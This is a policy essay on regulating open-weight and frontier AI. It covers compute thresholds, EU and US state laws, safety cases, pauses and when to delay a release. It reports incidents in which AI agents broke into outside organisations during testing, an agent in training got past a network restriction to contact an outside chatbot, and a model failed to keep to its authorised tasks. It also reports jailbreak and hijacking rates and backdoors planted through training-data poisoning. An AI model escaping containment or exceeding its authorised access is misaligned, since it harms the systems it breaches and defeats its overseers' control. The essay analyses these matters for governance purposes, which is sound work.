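The signatories argued that closed models can be breached, can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and concentrate critical technology in a few providers. With open weights, many researchers can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Defenders also need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, to simulate attacks and respond to them.

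Dario Amodei replied three days later on behalf of Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case.

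Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computing, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the signatories' best examples come from cybersecurity and Amodei's comes from biology. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines, but nobody can do this with human immune systems. Open weights could therefore favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, in which case a single answer for "open models" would be wrong for one of the two fields.

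Amodei's argument depends on a model that can guide people through the physical work as well as the theory. The laboratory trial did not find such an effect in mid-2025 models. If a later model can give such guidance, the asymmetry he describes seems very hard to counter, because a hospital with its own copy of the model still won't get a vaccine any sooner than trials and factories allow.

### The cyber case

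The signatories' strongest evidence is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The company turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on closed ones blocked its work. The attack itself came from agents built on a closed company's models, so keeping the weights on a server did not prevent it.

Still, the incident doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most capable models. Hosted access with fewer restrictions, like the access OpenAI and Anthropic give to approved defenders, might have worked as well if Hugging Face had already had it. But a company has to apply for such access before it knows it will be attacked.

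Some defenders want open models for reasons that approval wouldn't remove. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who work for the security company Hacktron, complain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* less about explicit refusals than about hidden limits on security work. They tried eight models on 15 flaws that the developers of a real web application had already fixed, and found that open models still trailed the best closed ones, by a small and shrinking margin. This is one vendor's test on one small application.

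The price of running a model also affects how much risk its release adds. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a November 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals, in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The lower price lets defenders test far more systems, but it is also available to attackers.

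AISI also lists benefits unrelated to defence. Users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it knowing that no provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. These benefits, like the risks, should be compared with what is already available. If similar models are already public, a new release may add little risk and little benefit. The more it improves on what people have, the more it is likely to add of both.

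Zhang counters the claim that access favours defenders with the familiar point that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. He also cites early polling of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The lag between closed and open models can partly offset this advantage. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything comparable.

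The preparation will have to be quick. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If open models matched September's GPT-6 Astra after the same lag of four to seven months, they would do so between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the past lag does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps, so these dates are an illustration, not a forecast.

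Even when a software company finds a flaw early, attackers can study the published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, working from fixes that had not yet reached users. For defenders, installing fixes quickly may therefore matter as much as having access to a good model.

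### What evidence would decide it

In biology, the most useful evidence would be a larger laboratory trial with more groups. The first group would have only the internet, the second a hosted model with its safeguards, the third the best older open model, and the fourth the new model without its refusals. The researchers would state in advance which kind of attacker the participants represent, using attributes like Zhang's, and include people with some training as well as beginners. The tasks would have to be harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. If the group with the new model did no better than the group with the older open model, the developer's claim of low marginal risk would be much stronger. With 430 people in each group, the trial would need over 1,700 participants, and no single developer is likely to pay for that at every release.

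Cheaper tests can show where a trial is worth the money. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly, and models mostly answered even when they identified a question as having both good and bad uses. But DualChem tests only the models' answers, and the biology trials have already shown that good answers don't necessarily lead to successful lab work.

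In cybersecurity, researchers could compare how much open models help attackers and defenders by measuring how long an attacker with an open model takes to turn a published fix into a working attack, how long users take to install the fix, and how many flaws defenders find with open models that they would otherwise have missed. If most users installed fixes before attackers could exploit them, the signatories' position would look much stronger. Records of real attacks before and after a major release would also help, though investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. A privately run copy leaves no logs with a provider, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that open models do no harm.

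## Proportionate rules for frontier training

A government can test a model before restricting its download, but a restriction on training has to come before the model exists. It imposes a definite burden to prevent a harm that may never happen. European courts have long judged restrictions like this by asking whether they are proportionate. The same standard can help decide how far a rule on training should go.

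### Four questions from European law

The Treaty on European Union limits EU action to what the treaties' objectives require. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar limit on restrictions of rights, including the freedom to run a business. The EU's Court of Justice spelled out the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Lawyers usually divide it into four steps:

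- Legitimate aim. The measure must pursue a goal that a government may properly pursue, such as public health.
- Suitability. The measure must be able to help achieve that goal.
- Necessity. No less burdensome measure would achieve the goal equally well.
- Balance. The harm the measure does must not be out of proportion to its benefits.

The court upheld the hormone ban. It also held that, where lawmakers have wide discretion, it would overturn a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, which leaves lawmakers room to act on incomplete evidence. American courts don't apply this test to ordinary business regulation, but an American legislature can still ask the same questions. California's lawmakers came close to doing so in the opening findings of SB 53, which call for developers to take care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

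Preventing a catastrophe is clearly a legitimate aim, so most disputes about training concern the other three steps. A ban fails the necessity step only if a less burdensome rule, such as a registration requirement, would protect the public just as well.

### Accidents before release

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

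After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some training and inference. Its *Path to Astra* and Axios reported that it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause its most capable models' other training, testing and inference involving tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

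A rule on releases would not have prevented these incidents, because none of them involved a customer. But the July break-ins happened during testing, and only the September escape clearly happened in a training run. The incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of an approaching catastrophe.

They also help to show which part of training needs control. In pre-training, a model only predicts text that the developer already holds, so it has no way to affect an outside computer. The risk of an accident begins when the developer lets the model run code or use a network, as many do in reinforcement learning, and this risk can arise at any amount of compute. Theft is a danger throughout training, since a thief can use weights saved before the run has finished.

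OpenAI could stop its runs because a developer can save the weights and resume later, which costs much less than abandoning a model. However, OpenAI alone decided when to stop and which runs to include.

### The law in December 2026

The EU and three American states have laws that apply to developers based on how much compute they use in training. California's law is in force, while those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

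| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut | Notify the Commission within two weeks; test the model and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
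| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a company filing before developing a model | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | A yearly company filing from 2027; incident reports within 72 hours; a safety framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

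Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before the model reaches the threshold, once the developer knows that it will. With the notification, the developer can submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might show that the model was trained inefficiently and performs far below the frontier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

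The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The compute count is therefore a first guess that the Commission or the developer can correct, although the developer has to prove its case. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how far its safety duties apply to a training run still in progress.

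The state laws have no procedure for rebutting the trigger. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as the original run, and covers a developer that intends to exceed it. New York's definition is the same. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't mention intention, so it is less clear whether the act covers a developer from the first day of a run.

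All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws exclude risks from information that is also publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because a rival's model already gives the same help.

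The rules on incidents are narrow given the events of 2026. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody might still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but a developer could reasonably argue that the July break-in fell outside the definition. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The laws would give regulators better warning if they also covered any unauthorised access to outside systems during training or testing.

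Legislators reduced the penalties too. SB 53's maximum was originally $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A company with €500 million in turnover could face an EU fine of €15 million. The state penalties for missing reports or breaking a safety framework also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, even though smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

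Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Auditors get access to unredacted documents and must not have a financial interest in the developer. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. But a compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which may be weak.

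The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The original proposal would have stopped states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but in November one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator's objection to a three-year block on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." This is a good objection because a threshold becomes less accurate within a few years as algorithms improve.

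### Three objections to thresholds

Critics object that a compute threshold burdens developers of harmless models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many will probably be ordinary products well behind the frontier by then. If all of them needed a licence, most of the regulator's work would be wasted.

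Existing laws limit this burden in several ways. The EU lets developers rebut the presumption, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. The American laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties. A bank that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model shouldn't become a frontier developer in California or New York, because those states' definitions are based on the compute the bank itself used.

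According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute also cost over $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered, and that figure would have risen as chips became cheaper. A cost test would limit the number of covered models, but it would also exempt later models just as capable as ones covered earlier.

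Industry groups estimate much higher costs from state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no information about the cost of frontier safety rules. Matt Schruers, the group's chief executive, argues that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. This is a fair concern about AI law in general, but small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ FLOP. The large companies that do can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

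The second objection is that a threshold misses dangerous models that developers train efficiently. This is harder to answer, because DeepSeek's R1 matched one of the best models of its day while staying well below the EU's threshold. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might then be needed. The revenue test creates a further gap, because a start-up with $1 billion from investors and no product could pay for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and still avoid the safety framework requirement.

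The EU's power to designate a smaller model is the best answer in current law, but the Commission needs evidence to use that power. Government institutes could provide some by regularly testing released models that fall below the training compute threshold. They would still miss a model that a small developer keeps to itself. A law could reduce this gap by requiring any developer that finds a specified dangerous ability in its model to report it, regardless of how much compute was used in training.

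Finally, critics warn that strict rules will drive training abroad. Moving a run doesn't necessarily avoid the state laws, which, according to Crowell & Moring, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. So a company that wants American customers has little to gain from training elsewhere. But the laws have much less influence over a foreign company that uses a model internally or sells it only in other markets.

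The risk of relocation also depends on how demanding the rule is. Developers would not move a cluster of 32,000 accelerators to avoid paperwork, but they might well move it to avoid a ban on the training run. The harshest restrictions therefore need the most international agreement.

### Notification, security and testing

Requiring developers to notify a regulator before a large training run addresses the risk that officials first hear of a powerful model after something has gone wrong. The developer has to file a few pages of paperwork and give up some secrecy about its plans. Because this burden is light, the amount of compute used is a sufficient trigger for the requirement.

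New York and Illinois come close to requiring this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Illinois filing covers much the same information, and neither law specifically requires developers to report a training run's planned compute, location or dates. With those details, regulators could compare the filing with records of chips and power. They should also ask whether the model will be able to use outside networks during training.

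The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company that failed to file throughout a 90-day training run would owe $90,000, or about 0.13% of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the compute cost. The low penalty suits a paperwork duty, but it would not deter a company that wanted to hide a run.

Security rules protect the weights from thieves, who could run the model without the safeguards of a hosted service. These rules also make research slower and more expensive because fewer employees can reach the weights and moving files takes longer. Some measures add little delay or expense, such as limiting outgoing traffic from the training cluster. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits takes up two terabytes. Copying it out at 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, compared with about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second. The limit wouldn't stop an employee with physical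 access to the storage.

Compute is a reasonable trigger for basic security requirements, since a model that is expensive to train is worth stealing whether or not it is dangerous. Protection against a foreign intelligence service costs much more, and governments should base that requirement on test results. The state laws require large developers to publish and follow their own security practices for unreleased weights but set no minimum level. The EU requires "adequate" protection, which gives a regulator more room to demand improvements.

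Tests at training milestones can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change course. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared early company policies, found that they typically included tests during training as well as before and after release. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled.

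Testing a model each time its training compute doubles is convenient across generations of models, but it leaves a long gap within a single run. In a 90-day run at constant speed, tests would fall on about days 11, 22, 45 and 90. The model could gain a dangerous ability on day 46 and go untested for more than six weeks. Extra tests at fixed times would shorten the gap but take more staff time and compute.

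These tests can be scheduled by compute count, but what the developer has to do next should depend on the results. During reinforcement learning, the developer should also test the model before first giving it tools or network access, because the danger can change sharply at that point without much extra compute.

### Safety cases and licences

A worrying test result would justify asking the developer for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, including training.

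Before a run continues, the developer could write a safety case arguing either that the model is unable to do serious harm or that its containment would hold if it tried. The first claim would need tests that bring out the model's full abilities, and the second would need outside experts to try to defeat the containment. Before the July break-in, OpenAI might sincerely have claimed that its test environment was secure. A safety case would have helped only if a reviewer had found the weakness, so the main benefit comes from independent criticism rather than the document.

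Reviews are expensive if training has to stop for them. Leaving 32,000 H100s idle for two weeks would cost about $11 million at the rental price behind Heim and Koessler's estimate, and $43 million at $4 per chip-hour. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. It would usually be more proportionate to let the run continue during the review, and stop it only if a test had found a dangerous ability or the containment had already failed. A compute count alone should not trigger a safety case, because most large runs won't meet either condition.

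Licensing goes further by prohibiting a training run until the government approves it. The New York and Illinois filing requirements resemble licensing because a company may not develop a model without filing, but neither law gives officials a safety standard for refusing a complete filing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill with a stronger power, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also place a duty of care on AI companies.

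Licensing is easiest to justify when penalties after the harm would come too late. A company can't compensate people for a pandemic, and the damages could far exceed everything it owns. For smaller harms, ordinary liability is a milder alternative. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could use training compute as one sign that harm was foreseeable.

Licensing causes delays and gives officials the power to choose which companies may compete. Large companies can afford the lawyers and may benefit if new rivals can't. A government could also refuse a licence for political reasons. The amount of training compute could determine who has to apply, but a refusal should require evidence about the model or the developer's security, and the developer should be able to appeal. Requiring a licence for every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would currently fail the necessity test, because governments have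 barely tried advance notice combined with mandatory testing.

### Caps, pauses and "Pacing the Frontier"

A cap forbids any training run above a set amount of compute, while a pause stops some or all training for a time. Both are meant for when nobody can show that the next model would be controllable. They also delay any good that model might do, in medicine for example, and the delay affects people who have nothing to do with the risk.

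A compute count is enough to define a training cap but not to justify one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years after a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect, a model trained at the cap would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The cap would slow progress without stopping it. A pause on particular activities is easier to match to the danger. For example, OpenAI's September pause targeted work that involved tools.

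Many people who build these models want governments to prepare for a broader slowdown. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

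The signatories worry that AI systems are speeding up AI research while competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Willison mentions that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. These examples show that AI already saves engineers work, but they are weaker evidence that research will soon accelerate beyond people's control, because writing code is only part of research.

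In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

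Leading companies could benefit from a slowdown that preserves their lead, so they have a stake in what they are supporting. But the signatories also include employees whose shares could lose value if progress slowed, and who know more than most outsiders about how these models behave. Their best argument is that companies find it hard to keep promises to stop. The early policies that METR compared set conditions for halting development. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A legal duty would protect a cautious company from rivals under the same law, but not from rivals abroad.

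A narrow pause could pass the proportionality test now. Suppose a model reaches an outside system without permission during training. A regulator could order the developer to stop only the runs that use the same containment, and lift the order once an independent tester confirms the repair. The order should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing it. Neither the incident nor the remedy depends on how many FLOP the run has used.

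A general pause would be much harder to justify. Each participating country would need to know that the others had stopped, and most of the hardware that could prove this still requires research. Without that proof, a pause would mainly hold back the developers who obeyed it. Developing ways to verify a pause costs far less than stopping training, so a government can reasonably support that part of the signatories' request even if it doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary.

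## Proportionate rules for model downloads

A regulator deciding whether and how a model may be downloaded can test the finished model, but has only one chance to act on the results. The proportionality test has the same four steps as for training. Here the regulator weighs the marginal risk of the release and can choose measures ranging from unrestricted publication to no release.

### Six ways to handle a finished model

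| Measure | What it can achieve | Main burden | When it is proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without conditions | Nothing beyond the developer's own precautions | None | The model is well behind those already public |
| Testing first | Finds some dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back | Staff time, compute and a short wait | The model is close to the best open models or ahead of them |
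| Hosted release first | Shows how people use and misuse the model while the provider can still stop them | Servers and monitoring; users who need a private copy must wait | Tests leave a doubt that real use could settle |
| Delay | Gives testers and defenders more time | Everyone waits, including defenders who lack access | More time would probably reveal or reduce the danger |
| Weights for vetted users only | Keeps research going that needs the weights | Vetting, secure storage and exclusion of everyone else | The model is too dangerous for the public, and a few trustworthy groups need it |
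| No release | Keeps the weights from everyone outside the developer, unless someone steals them | Loss of all the benefits of independent copies | The harm would be severe and nothing milder would prevent it |

Most open-weight models need no conditions. Tse and colleagues place a model in a "green zone" if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even after someone had removed its refusals or trained it to do harm. Developers should still document these models and follow up on reports of problems. For a model far behind those already public, a compulsory test would fail the necessity step, because attackers could already use better models regardless of the result.

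Testing before release is the mildest condition that can catch a dangerous ability before it spreads. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have tested their models privately, but outsiders can't tell. This is a good reason to legally require testing for models near the frontier.

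Such a duty needs a trigger. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reviewed open-weight models in 2024, recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. A compute threshold could be one criterion, but it would have missed DeepSeek's R1. Since a model already exists before its weights are released, a regulator can use a short set of benchmark questions as a second trigger. This would cheaply catch efficiently trained and distilled models.

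If a developer first releases a model in hosted form, real use can reveal jailbreaks and kinds of misuse that testers didn't think of. SmarterX describes a plan by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to start with a monitored API and widen access, up to full publication, only when the evidence supports it. The developer still has to test a modified version of the model, because hosted use can't show what people could do after fine-tuning the weights themselves.

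Hosting is also harder for some developers than for others. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while training their next models. A university would have a similar problem, although it could pay a commercial host. A rule should therefore let developers either host the model or gather the same evidence another way.

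A gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights reduces risk only if problems found during that time would stop the release. Moonshot shortened the gap for Kimi K3 by uploading the weights a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

Delaying public downloads of a model to give defenders time to prepare suits cybersecurity, where companies can repair flaws within months, better than biology. The delay would achieve much less if defenders had no access to the model either.

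For models too dangerous to publish but useful to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to approved researchers, as dbGaP and the UK Biobank do with biomedical data. But a single leak ends the restriction for everyone. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of recipients, so this measure works only for small groups. Özcan and colleagues also recommend sandboxes, in which researchers work with the model without getting a copy. If a sandbox lets them examine the model's internal processing as well as its answers, it could replace many of these downloads.

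An even milder option is for a developer to publish the weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Such a licence may influence a company that fears a lawsuit, but it won't stop anyone prepared to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A refusal to release need not be permanent. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer whose model crosses a red line suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again. This is sensible because defences can improve. A model that could exploit half of all company networks this year might be fairly harmless once most companies have fixed the flaws it exploits. Özcan and colleagues still expect that some future models may never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without them. Hosted access could then provide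 some of the benefits, but on the provider's terms.

### When waiting pays

A simple inequality shows when a delay is worth its cost:

p × q × H > c

Here p is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has found yet, and q is the chance that the delay would reveal it. H is the harm that publishing such a model would add, and c is the cost of the delay. H and c must be in the same unit, for example billions of dollars.

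Suppose q is 50%, H is 100 and c is 0.5. If p is 2%, the delay prevents an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1, which is twice the loss c that the delay causes. If p is 0.5%, it prevents only 0.25, so the developer should publish. The break-even point is p = 1%.

These inputs are invented, and some would be much harder to estimate than others. The cost of delay is the easiest, because developers know roughly what sales they would lose and users can say what they are waiting for. Regulators could estimate q by hiding a known ability in a test model and counting how often evaluators find it within a month. There is almost no track record for estimating p, since few models have been near the frontier and each new one differs from the last. H is at least as hard to estimate, because the worst harms have never happened.

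The uncertainty about H makes the formula easy to abuse. If H were 10,000 instead of 100, a delay would be justified whenever p was above 0.01%, and hardly any developer could prove that its model was safer than that. A regulator could justify any delay by imagining a large enough catastrophe. It should therefore have to explain how an attacker would cause the harm, which step the model would make easier and why existing models would not help as much. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate c.

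H also depends on what other developers do. If there is an even chance that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model anyway, delay prevents only about half the harm, so H falls to 50 and the delay in the 2% case only breaks even. If the developer would publish regardless of what it learned, the test results would prevent no harm. However, a delay can be useful even if it reveals nothing, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. A fuller calculation would add the value of those repairs to the left-hand side.

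Each extra month of delay prevents less harm than the one before. Suppose each month costs 0.5 and gives testers a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability they have missed so far. With p at 2% and H at 100, the first month prevents an expected harm of 0.6. The second prevents 0.42, which is less than it costs, because testers may already have found the ability. A sensible rule would therefore allow a short period for testing and extend it only if the results raised the estimate of p.

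### Banning businesses from using foreign models

In July 2026, some American officials wanted a different kind of restriction, on the users of Chinese models. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, would effectively bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. On 24 July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the government seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies to protect investment in American frontier models.

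Dario Amodei argued on behalf of Anthropic that a ban on business use of published models would not address either of his main security concerns. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them for military superiority or repression. It could do this with a model it never published, so stopping American businesses from using published ones would not prevent it. His second concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to do so, and the ban would leave everyone else free to download the same weights. The ban therefore fails at the suitability step for both aims.

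Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the misconduct the government alleges against Chinese developers involved fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, not open weights. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, denied distilling American models, and GZERO Media reports that several researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible. If the accusations are true, stricter account checks and better enforcement of the chip rules would address the misconduct directly.

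Amodei wants action against both distillation and chip smuggling. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that his remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. That is a fair warning about Anthropic's interests, but his argument about suitability doesn't depend on them, and a ban would have protected Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors.

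Supporters of restrictions can reply that Amodei judged the ban by the wrong aims. In *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Rogin and Frankel describe a concern that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards, safety rules and even political assumptions in software that governments, hospitals and banks use for decades. A ban on business use would reduce dependence on Chinese AI.

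They can also point to flaws that put users at risk. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists several. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

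A ban is suitable for this purpose, because a bank that never runs a model can't be harmed by its faulty code. It is harder to show that a ban is necessary. Closed models can also be jailbroken and hijacked, and in CAISI's tests OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. There is also no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model, but Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can create one, and users have no reliable way to check. A rule that kept unverified models out of power grids, water systems and government networks would deal with the most serious cases, but extending it to a start-up that uses Qwen to sort invoices would be hard to justify.

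The remaining argument for a ban is that it would protect American investment. Truth on the Market quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier development. A ban might well increase that investment, but it would raise costs for every American business that prefers a cheap model. It would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 when the company needed it to investigate the July break-in. The Manhattan Institute and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, would rather compete with Chinese models by publishing better American ones.

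### Five proposals

Several groups have proposed more general rules for publishing weights. They differ mainly in who has to make the case.

| Proposal | What decides whether the weights come out | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Access in tiers, according to demonstrated safety | The developer |
| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Green, yellow and red zones, with lower danger thresholds for open models | The developer, with outside audits of the most capable models |
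| Manhattan Institute, 2026 | A regular schedule, if the model passes an independent evaluation | The developer, which gets legal protection in return |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Neither side in advance; the tests decide |
| The industry letter, July 2026 | The developer's own decision, with no new restrictions | Anyone who wants a restriction |

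Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to publish a powerful model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They object to letting each company decide for itself, as happens now. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that these benchmarks don't measure the ability Anthropic was worried about. Even so, one company's caution does little good if another publishes an equally dangerous model under a laxer standard.

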